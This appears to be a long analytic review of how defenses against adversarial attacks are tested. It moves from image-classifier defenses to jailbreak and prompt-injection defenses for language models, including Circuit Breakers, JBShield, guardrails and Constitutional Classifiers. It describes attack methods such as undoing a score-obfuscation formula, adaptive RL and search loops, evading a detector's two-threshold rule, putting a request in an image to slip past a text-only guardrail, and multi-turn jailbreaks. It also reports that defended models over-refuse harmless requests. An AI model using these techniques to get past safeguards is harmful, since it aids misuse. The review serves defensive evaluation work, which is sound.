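| Reverses direction when progress stalls | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
| Sometimes keeps a worse image | 32.4% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
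| Does so less and less often | 61.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

DLD's lowest score is 66.3%, well above the 41.5% and 17.5% of the two versions of AAA. Fu and colleagues call DLD's score the equilibrium of a game in which attacker and defender both play optimally, but their attacker has only four moves. The attack that did best against DLD is also weak, leaving 61.5% accuracy on the undefended network, compared with 3.1% for ordinary Square Attack.

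They also prove that the ordinary attack will almost certainly fail against a randomized version of DLD, even with unlimited queries, if the network's scores change little from step to step. Unlike a certificate, this proof covers only this kind of attack.

DLD's formulas seem to allow a much stronger attack. The first line stays at or above $b + 1.8$ and the second at or below it, so an attacker can tell which line produced a displayed lead. For example, a displayed lead of 6.3 lies between 6 and 7.8, so it comes from the second line, and the true lead is 6 + (7.8 − 6.3)/0.3 = 11. An attacker who knows the two constants behind the formulas can therefore undo DLD and run ordinary Square Attack on the true values, provided the service reports its scores precisely enough. None of the four attacks does this. By Kerckhoffs's principle, keeping the constants secret would not be a sound defense.

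Dashtbani and colleagues proposed a defense, Random Logit Scaling, along with their attack on AAA. For each query, it multiplies all the logits by a single random number. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues tested it alongside AAA and their own Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026). Sadeghzadeh worked on both papers. For each query, GCD computes scores that keep the top label but would send an attacker in a misleading direction. The test used 1,000 ImageNet images and two modified versions of Square Attack, one averaging ten answers per image, as in EOT, and the other using Pendulum.

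| Defense | Attack success, averaging | Attack success, Pendulum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, wave | 21.94% | 40.53% | 40.53% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 36.19% | 23.55% | 36.19% |
| GCD | 24.04% | 30.12% | 30.12% |

AAA and Random Logit Scaling each did worst against the attack suited to it. On the same network, ordinary Square Attack had succeeded 26.74% of the time against AAA and 33.83% against GCD, making AAA look like the better defense, but here too a better attack reversed the ranking.

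GCD has the lowest figure in the last column, but neither attack was designed for it. GCD makes no random choices, so averaging ten of its answers gives the same answer, and Pendulum was built to defeat AAA. Both attacks succeeded less often than ordinary Square Attack (33.83%), which suggests that they were poorly suited to GCD, not that GCD resists adaptive attackers. Javeri and colleagues did not include DLD in the comparison.

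Random Logit Scaling may also be weaker than its 36.19% suggests. Multiplying all the logits by the same number does not change the difference of logits ratio that AutoAttack uses, so an attacker who computes this ratio from the returned scores could in principle ignore the random factor without averaging. Rounding would interfere when the factor is so large that most of the returned probabilities become zero, but the attacker could then query again and might get a smaller one.

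## Twelve defenses for language models, 2025

Language models write free text instead of choosing from a list of labels, and people attack them for different reasons. In a jailbreak, the user wants a forbidden answer, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for the user. The model may follow those instructions and, for example, send the user's private files to a stranger.

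Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defenses against these two threats. The fourteen researchers, who included Tramèr, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. Most of the papers that introduced the defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, and these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

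### Four kinds of defense

Some of the defenses add wording to the model's prompt, some retrain the model on examples, some filter its input or output, and some rely on a secret check.

| Kind | Defense | Idea | Success of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text with special symbols | over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
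| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimized against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Disrupts the model's internal values when it starts a harmful answer | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Teaches the model to ignore instructions inside data | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Does the same for a model that uses tools | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | 90% or more |
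| Filter | PIGuard | Another filter of the same type | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the input | every time |
| Secret check | MELON | Reruns the model without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 95% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one roughly as its own paper had. Circuit Breakers faced jailbreaks from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, while PIGuard faced prompt injections in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a model reads messages and uses tools.

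The twelve are not a random sample either, because Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that make the model plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Hidden instructions cannot change a plan that already exists, so the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios. Such defenses suit only some tasks and make the model less useful, but they come closer to providing a certificate than the other defenses here.

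Carlini suggested in 2020 that many authors test their defenses badly because they lack experience in security, but that doesn't fit all of these cases. Wagner, who helped break defensive distillation and the defenses of 2018, co-authored both StruQ and Meta SecAlign. Chawin Sitawarin co-authored StruQ and was later a main author of the study that broke it.

### The attack loop

All the attacks used the same loop:

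1. Propose some candidate texts.
2. Score them by trying them on the defended model.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the way of proposing, and start again.

The gradient version estimates which word swaps would make a harmful reply more likely. Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable for text and used it only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time.

In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model writes an attack, receives the reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It runs 32 of these sessions for each target, and training then adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely. The model failed almost completely against Data Sentinel at first, but midway through training it had a few partial successes and then improved rapidly.

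The search version of the attack keeps a varied pool of earlier attempts, and a language model rewrites some of them at each step. A second model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, because knowing only whether an attempt succeeded would reduce the search to guessing. The ratings guide the search as the loss guides PGD, though much less precisely. This attack could query the defended model up to 800 times per scenario.

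Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defense worked, and 95% of the time with access to the paper and code. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing what the model is asked to do in the second run, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret.

In the fourth version, people did the proposing. More than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

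### Static test sets

Many developers test defenses on a static test set, a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. The test data then exist before the model does, which turns the robustness evaluation on Carlini's slides back into an ordinary evaluation. Anyone can reproduce the score, but developers may have trained on the same attacks or very similar ones.

Nasr and colleagues compared AgentDojo's standard attack, a fixed template, with their search. These are some of the results:

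| Model and defense | Success of the standard attack | Success of the search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defense | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| Meta SecAlign (a retrained Llama 3.3 70B) | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defense | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defense | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 76% |

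Meta SecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Their retraining lowered the standard attack's success rate by 30 percentage points but lowered the search's by only four, although it raised the median number of queries the search needed from 14 to 37. GPT-5 Mini resisted the standard attack completely with no added defense, so almost any defense added to it would have looked perfect on that test.

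The two bottom rows are exceptions to the general failure of the defenses. Spotlighting lowered the search's success on GPT-5 Mini by 28 points, which is too much to be explained by sampling error on 80 scenarios. But each figure comes from a single run of a search whose results vary a lot. Nasr and colleagues believe that a search with a larger budget would also succeed against GPT-5 Mini most of the time, though they didn't test this. PIGuard also helped, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

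Training on a fixed list of attacks has the same weakness as testing on one. Nasr and colleagues compare the three retrained models to earlier image classifiers rather than to the network of Mądry and colleagues. Those classifiers were trained on attacks prepared in advance, and new attacks soon defeated them.

### Human testers

People were rarely useful for attacking image classifiers, because PGD finds better changes to pixels than anyone could by hand. With language models, people often find better attacks than automated methods do. In 29 scenarios that both the contest and the search covered, at least one participant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

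This compares one run of a search program with a crowd of up to several hundred people. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the program. The program would probably also have done better with several independent runs. The contest therefore shows that successful attacks existed in all 29 scenarios, but not that a typical person attacks better than the program.

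Success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. In one scenario, 29% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defense and 44% succeeded with Spotlighting, but Spotlighting is unlikely to have made the model that much easier to attack. Participants chose how often to submit, some were beginners, and anyone who had found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, because shorter attacks scored more points.

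Nasr and colleagues recommend that authors spend time attacking their own defense by hand and make it easy for others to do the same. But human testing is expensive, and nobody can repeat a contest under identical conditions for the next defense.

### No limit, no PGD and an unreliable judge

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the move to language models has made progress harder to track. One reason is that language models have no counterpart to the limit of 8/255. An attacker can write anything, and it isn't always clear what should count as an attack. If a user asks the model to repeat a harmful text they pasted in, and it does, the user has gained nothing.

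Searching for attacks is harder too, because an attacker has to replace whole words instead of changing pixels slightly, so the gradient is only a rough guide. The best-known gradient attack on language models, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a string of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a request and swaps them one at a time. It usually tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, and people still find attacks that it misses. If GCG fails to break a model, that is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness than if PGD fails on a plain image classifier.

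The models that judge whether an attack succeeded also make mistakes, as Mu's comparison showed, and Rando and colleagues list several ways they distort scores. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless. An attack may fool the judge as well as the defended model, and the success then goes unrecorded. A defense that filters its output with the same judge will get a perfect score, no matter how many harmful answers the judge misses.

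Attacks can also exploit the scoring. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ with reinforcement learning, their program learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This raised the score without revealing anything about the defense, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Commercial models add another difficulty, since companies update them without notice and a result may not hold a month later.

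Rando and colleagues also present opposing views. One is that jailbreaks are conceptually simpler than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain behaviour in every context, while a classifier must give each label in the right context. That might help someone building a defense, but a tester still has to search for the exceptions. Another is that several layers of imperfect protection may be safe enough. This may well be true, but checking it requires a good estimate of how often the layers fail together, and weak attacks make that estimate too low.

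### Circuit Breakers from 2024 to 2025

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted a defense that would still work after an attack had got past the refusal. They trained a copy of a model on harmful answers, $x_s$, and ordinary conversations, $x_r$. With $h$ for the original model's internal values and $h'$ for the copy's, the training loss is

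$$c_s \max\big(0,\, \cos(h(x_s),\, h'(x_s))\big) + c_r\, \|h(x_r) - h'(x_r)\|_2 .$$

The first term reaches zero when the copy's values for a harmful text are at right angles to the original's. The copy then tends to produce nonsense or a refusal instead of finishing the answer. The second term keeps the copy's behaviour on ordinary text the same as the original's. The constants $c_s$ and $c_r$ gradually shift weight from the first term to the second during training.

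In ten tests on Llama 3 8B, one of them without any attack, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5%. Cygnet, a version with further protections, gave no harmful answers in nine of the ten tests. Zou and colleagues expected the method to generalize to unforeseen attacks because it needs no training on specific ones, but Nasr and colleagues list it among defenses trained on known attacks. Zou and colleagues limited their claim to harmful content in conversations with one request and one reply. They used static attacks to choose the method's settings.

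The team was experienced. Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson had helped invent GCG, Kolter had worked on randomized smoothing, and Andriushchenko had co-founded RobustBench.

The most successful attack in the original tests on the Llama model changed the numbers that represent each token inside the model, which nobody can do by typing. The attack works much like PGD on an image, and it succeeded 9.6% of the time. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that an outside group made three changes to the attack and then succeeded every time on both released models. Zou and colleagues had called such an attacker unrealistically strong, so this result matters little for someone typing into a chat window, but it shows that the training had not removed the model's ability to produce harmful answers.

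Attacks made of ordinary tokens also improved. GCG searches for text that makes the model begin its reply with a fixed, compliant phrase. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that instead rewards any reply a judge considers harmful. On 200 HarmBench requests, this raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 23%. The rate reached 50% on a subset of requests where GCG had already broken the undefended model, when the search started from the most harmful replies to those attacks. The same judge guided the search and scored the results, so some of these successes may be replies the judge wrongly counted as harmful. The defended model also often began to stutter late in its answers. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports a 25% success rate for a single text used with many requests.

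Not every new attack did better. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) used a model to generate GCG-style attacks on an older Llama model defended by circuit breakers. The attacks succeeded on none of the 100 requests in one test set and only 10 of 520 in another.

Multi-turn conversations broke the defenses far more often. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests. Up to three testers tried each request separately, and the results were checked by reviewers and then by a language model. The testers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against Cygnet, compared with 0% for the text-based attacks in the original paper. They succeeded more often against Cygnet than against the plain circuit-breaker model, although Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better.

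Li and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because their testers could use several turns and change tactics. But the testers saw only a chat window, while some of the automated attacks used the model's weights. The results don't contradict the original claim about single-turn conversations, but people normally talk to chatbots for more than one turn. Li and colleagues sent their results to the defenses' developers before publication, and they thank Zou, Phan and Hendrycks (another Circuit Breakers author) for assistance and feedback.

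*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) later automated this kind of attack with a program that works up to a request over several turns. The program succeeded 54.2% of the time against the plain circuit-breaker model, only slightly less often than against the undefended one. The automated judges were sometimes wrong, so the researchers repeated five of the successful attacks by hand to confirm them. The reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues then reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench.

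Circuit Breakers may also have made the model refuse more harmless requests. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a blog post from the week the code came out, reports that the model's refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5% on a benchmark of harmless questions that sound suspicious. Zou and colleagues had measured a rise from 2.2% to 6.2% on ordinary conversations. One of the blog's testers checked both figures and attributed the difference to the datasets. In the forum discussion of the post, the tester describes the model refusing a plea for help with getting Covid treatment "without breaking the law". A model that refuses more requests of every kind will also refuse more attacks, so part of the apparent robustness may come from these extra refusals.

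The blog post also calls the model moderately vulnerable, because the fourth opening phrase its authors tried as a target for the attack worked. A commenter objected that they had tuned and tested the attack on the same single example, and that making attackers work four times as hard would already be a strong result. One example can disprove perfect robustness, but it can't show how much harder attacks have become. The REINFORCE results are more useful for this, since the same attack succeeded on 73% of requests without circuit breakers and 23% with them. The defense therefore made some attacks much less successful, though stronger ones later defeated it. The testers called the defense a major step forward.

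### The guardrail's own share of refusals

A guardrail is a filter that can block a request to a chatbot before it reaches the model. If the guardrail lets the request through, the model may still refuse it. Researchers usually count both kinds of refusal in the guardrail's published score.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted a guardrail's blocks separately. Blocks are easy to count because the guardrail returns a fixed message and the model never answers. The team tested the WildGuard guardrail in front of two models that accept both text and images, with 100 harmful requests per test. In two of the three settings, the attacker had disguised each request, for example as a programming exercise.

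| What the guardrail reads | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request is inside an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The first two settings can occur in practice. WildGuard reads only text, so an attacker can bypass it by putting the request in a picture. It also blocked no harmless pictures, which confirms that it didn't process their contents. The third setting can occur only in a laboratory, since a real guardrail has no access to the plain request behind an attack. Giving the guardrail that request reduced the attacks' success rate from 25–48% to 1%.

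An evaluator can easily create the third setting by accident. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to published test code that stores each prompt in a single field, without distinguishing the original request from what the attacker sent. They found the same flaw in four other test programs and in the benchmark itself. In their largest case, a defense called ECSO seemed to lower the attack's success by 63 points when it could read the plain request, but by only 3 points when it read what the attacker had sent. The 3-point drop was not statistically significant.

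The attacks in this case may be good. The score is wrong because it is for a system that nobody could deploy, and a stronger attack would not fix that. The guardrail's share of refusals also doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. If the model would have refused a request anyway, the guardrail made the system no safer by refusing it.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield looks for jailbreaks in a model's internal values. It scores how toxic a request seems and how much it resembles a known type of jailbreak, and flags the request only if both scores exceed their thresholds. The JBShield paper reports that no GCG-based attack succeeded against the defense on Llama 3 8B, even when the attack accounted for both scores. The paper does not describe that attack in detail, and Derya and Sunar could not find code for it.

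JBShield flags a request only if both scores are above their thresholds, so an attacker can evade it by keeping just one of them low. If both thresholds are 0.5, a request with a toxicity score of 0.4 and a jailbreak score of 0.99 passes, even though the jailbreak score is far above its threshold. Derya and Sunar modified GCG to weaken the model's tendency to refuse while keeping the toxicity score low. Every attack they produced had a jailbreak score above the threshold, but that alone was not enough for JBShield to flag it.

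The attack's reported success rate was 53.4% against the detector and 30.7% against the full system, which also adjusts the model's internal values. Both rates exclude requests for which the search produced no candidate attack. Counting all 100 requests, the attack succeeded on 47 against the detector and 27 against the full system. A simpler version that only lowered the toxicity score also succeeded on 47 against the detector, so the more elaborate attack may not have been necessary.

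Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the model's internal values align with a direction associated with refusal, at three layers and for the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It learns from examples which combinations of these numbers are typical of harmless requests and which are typical of plainly harmful ones. It flags requests that are too far from both groups, and lets plainly harmful ones pass because the model is expected to refuse them anyway. With a threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary requests by mistake, it caught all 164 attacks made for JBShield.

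They also designed attacks against RTV with full knowledge of how it works. The best succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. Derya and Sunar explain that the attacker's two aims conflict, because the changes that stop the model from refusing also make the 15 numbers look unusual.

This test is more careful than the one described in JBShield, but there are signs that a better attack exists. The attacks imitated only harmless requests, although RTV also accepts requests that look plainly harmful. Of the five values tried for the constant that balances the two aims, the smallest worked best, so an even smaller one might work better. RTV also missed 42% of the prompts from PAIR, an older attack that uses a language model to write natural-sounding requests. If more than one in six of the missed prompts gets a harmful answer, PAIR does better than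 the attack designed for RTV.

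## Safeguards on deployed models, 2025 to 2026

People who test a research defense usually have its code and often its weights, but outsiders who test a commercial chatbot see only its replies. The company can put filters around the model without describing them, change them without notice, and close the accounts of people who trigger them. A test result therefore applies to the system as it was on the day of the test, and outsiders usually can't repeat the test later.

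In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, took six hours to develop an attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so this result applies to an earlier version. According to The Decoder, a configuration problem prevented the Institute from verifying the final version. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also returned around 1 July with a new safeguard, a classifier that blocks the jailbreak behind recent US export controls in over 99% of cases. Tests from June may not apply to the new version, and the 99% figure covers only one known technique.

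### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of one of its product safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put two filters around a model. One reads what the user writes, and the other reads the reply as it appears and can stop it midway. To train the filters, they wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. They then had a language model generate examples of each.

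The safeguards were meant above all to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. One lucky answer is of little use to someone without expertise who wants to build a weapon, because they need help with many steps and can't tell which answers are wrong.

To test a prototype safeguard, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. Anthropic reported over 3,000 hours of testing, which is a cautious figure because the best estimate from usage logs was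 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, too much for a commercial product. As with Circuit Breakers, some of its apparent robustness may have come from refusing so much. One report seemed to succeed only because a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the output filter had flagged the response. Sharma and colleagues reasonably did not count this against the classifiers, but a user of a real product would still have received the text. Other errors made the defense look worse than it was. Many of the best reports exploited the automatic grader more than they defeated the filters.

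Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation and had far fewer false alarms. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant, and increased computation by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a fixed set of prepared attacks concerning chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, this version underwent only automated tests. Human testers had examined only the earlier version, which was too restrictive to use.

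Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their attacks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

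This doesn't refute the earlier claim, because the questions were different and the filters probably were too. Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. The grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, but in a product it could investigate suspicious users and fix the flaws they found. Still, two months without a universal jailbreak were evidently weak evidence that none existed.

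The programmer Simon Willison objected to the goal itself, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The nine reports with answers to more than six of the ten questions support this objection. They count as failures under the bounty's main criterion, but those answers might still be useful to someone who needs help with only a few steps.

### The later version

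In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four systems that human testers attacked for bounties. In the final system, a detector that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activations during every conversation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger filter, which evaluates the question and answer together. An attack counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions in at least half the usual detail, and as universal if it got answers to all eight.

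| System | Testers' queries | Serious attacks found | Universal attacks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design with separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One filter that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Cunningham and colleagues rank the systems by serious attacks per thousand queries. The final version has the lowest rate, 0.005, but that rate comes from a single attack. If the final version were as easy to break as the one before it, testers would have found 1.7 serious attacks on average in 198,000 queries, and at most one about half the time. Even at the earliest design's rate, they would have found at most one about 12% of the time. The bounty rules and the questions also changed between rounds. The final version may well be the most robust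 of the four, but these counts are only weak evidence of that.

Similar caution applies to the zeros in the last column. Expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. For the final version, Anthropic reported that 1,700 hours of testing had produced "no universal jailbreak yet".

The evidence on flag rates and extra computation is much better. In a month of real traffic, the final version flagged 0.05% of queries, and Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own copy of the earlier design, which would make the drop about a third.

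### Effort as a measure

The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have given them all the same result. The Institute instead measures how long its experts take to get past a model's safeguards. For two leading models released six months apart, getting answers about biological misuse took ten minutes on one and more than seven hours on the other. The faster attack used a publicly known weakness, while the slower one required a new method.

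This progress is uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the Institute's attack team described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful topics. The Institute also found that more capable models were not noticeably harder to break, with capability explaining only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes the improvements mainly to how much companies invest in safeguards.

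The nonprofit FAR.AI measures the effort of an attack in money. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 random combinations drawn from 67 known attack techniques on each of four models in July 2026. They call an attack universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five fields. They found 63 universal attacks on Grok 4.5 and estimate that finding one costs $58. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they found 18 and estimate a cost of $278. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates a cost of more than $14,000, if a universal attack exists at all.

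A lower limit like this is a statistical inference. If 0.3% of the possible combinations worked, 1,000 random draws would miss all of them only 5% of the time. The true share is therefore probably smaller, which means a random search would take more than 300 tries on average. But attackers need not draw at random. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 of 500 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an expert would usually have succeeded on the first or second try. Timm and colleagues also left out every method that adapts to the target's replies. The $14,000 is a lower limit for one way of searching and is weak evidence of what the cheapest attack would cost.

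Like robust accuracy, the hours attackers spend give only an upper bound. If an expert breaks a model in seven hours, the least effort required is at most seven hours, and a better attacker might need one. Thousands of hours without a successful attack don't establish a minimum. Totals for a whole crowd can also sound more impressive than they are, because many people who each stop after a day or two may never find what one persistent person finds in a week. The four universal attacks on Anthropic's earlier design took 27 hours each on average, about as long as a typical active participant had spent on the prototype.

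Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that a model isn't more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. This was right for the defenses they tested, which were supposed to leave few adversarial examples. Slowing the search did not make those examples any rarer, and the attacker had the weights and could search in private for as long as necessary.

A company that runs its own model makes a claim more like AAA's, which concerned a limited number of queries. For such a claim, the effort an attack takes can matter. Every attempt passes through the company's servers, so the company can notice an account that keeps triggering the filters and close it. Seven hours of blocked requests give it much more evidence than ten minutes do. It can also repair a flaw, so that the next attacker has to start again. The Institute argues that even a temporary delay gives society time to prepare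 before dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available.

The effort an attack requires stops protecting a model once the company loses this control. People who download an open-weight model can switch off its filters, and no one can repair their copies, so the 2018 view applies to them in full. It also applies from the time an attack becomes public until the company responds, because the first person spends seven hours on the attack and everyone else spends a few minutes. This is presumably one reason Anthropic runs a permanent bounty for universal jailbreaks on its deployed systems. Since May 2025, Anthropic has also accepted reports of biological-weapons jailbreaks that people find on public forums. Better tools can also reduce the effort required. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended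 systems.

Results from different testers are hard to compare because each defines a universal jailbreak differently. Anthropic's first bounty required answers to all ten questions, while FAR.AI requires answers to just over 75% of questions in a single field.

### Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

The fixed attacks that failed on Fable 5 in FAR.AI's test had also failed in a larger study from June 2026, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026). Franco tested two Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, ranging from insults to malware, and added their successor, Fable 5.1, some months later. The fixed attacks disguised each request in six ways, for 46,956 attempts per model. Franco also used a tree search, in which an attacker model wrote several versions of a request, kept the most promising and rewrote them for up to three rounds.

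| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, share of attempts | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, share of requests | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, share of requests | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, share of requests that got a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

The first row slightly understates the strength of the static attacks because it counts each request six times. If the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 all involved different requests, the static attacks succeeded on 1.0% of requests, still far below the tree search's 8.5%. Adapting to the target may not explain the whole gap. In an early count, 247 of the 477 successful tree searches on Fable 5 succeeded in the first round, probably before the attacker model had learned anything from the target's refusals. Much of the advantage may come from having a model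 reword each request individually.

The last row qualifies Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8. Across the tree search and the persuasion test, Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When the models did reply, the tree search broke both about equally often. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's apparent robustness to this attack came from refusing to engage. But Fable 5 kept its lead under persuasion even among answered requests, where the attack succeeded 0.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8.

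An empty reply prevents misuse as well as a polite refusal does, so the unadjusted figures are not wrong. The adjusted figures describe how a model behaves when it does answer, but they are an imperfect comparison because the two models answered different requests. If Fable 5 gave empty replies to the most harmful requests, the ones it answered were milder. Empty replies become a problem when harmless requests also receive them, and Franco did not test any harmless requests.

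The results also depended on how replies were scored. In the June version of the study, a request counted as broken if two of three judge models agreed, and one of the three approved practically everything. Under that rule, the tree search reached 11.5% on Opus 4.8 and 6.1% on Fable 5. Franco later had five judges rate the same replies and required four to agree, which gave the lower figures in the table. Requiring all five to agree would lower the combined rate for tree search and persuasion on Opus 4.8 from 5.76% to 1.37%.

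Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on both attacks, most clearly under persuasion. Franco tested Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a good result for one version does not reliably predict the result for the next. These figures also do not fully reflect what an ordinary user would face, because Franco did not model the finished products' output filters and monitoring.

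### Counting attacks

Franco also emphasizes the totals of 1,315 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5. But such totals grow with the number of requests and attacks a tester tries. They also depend on the tester's skill, as the 63 and 385 universal attacks on the same Grok model illustrate.

The number of attacks also depends on when two attacks count as separate. Timm and colleagues count every variant, even those that differ only in text formatting. They correct for near-duplicates in their cost estimates, but not in the totals. A single fix might stop 300 of the 385 attacks on Grok 4.5, or only one. Prizes also affect the count in contests. The public demonstration of Constitutional Classifiers promised money to the first person to pass all eight levels and the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, so later participants had less reason to report anything.

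The number of attacks that separate teams both find can be more informative than the total. Suppose two teams each find ten attacks on a model. If eight of them are the same, a standard estimate of how many exist is 10 × 10 / 8, or about 12. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100. Each team reports ten attacks in either case, but the company could fix most of the flaws in the first case and only a small share in the second. The estimate is usually too low because it assumes that all attacks are equally easy to find, when in practice teams tend to find the same easy ones.

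*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured this kind of overlap on a small open-weight model. Two independent runs of the same automated attack on the model without safeguards succeeded on largely the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62.

They used this figure as a baseline for a question about layered safeguards. Companies stack several filters in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two filters let through shares $a$ and $b$ of the same set of attacks, the share that gets past both is

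$$ab + r\,s_a s_b, \qquad s_a = \sqrt{a - a^2}, \quad s_b = \sqrt{b - b^2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their failures. Two filters that each miss 10% would together miss only 1% if their failures were unrelated, but 6.4% if the correlation were 0.6.

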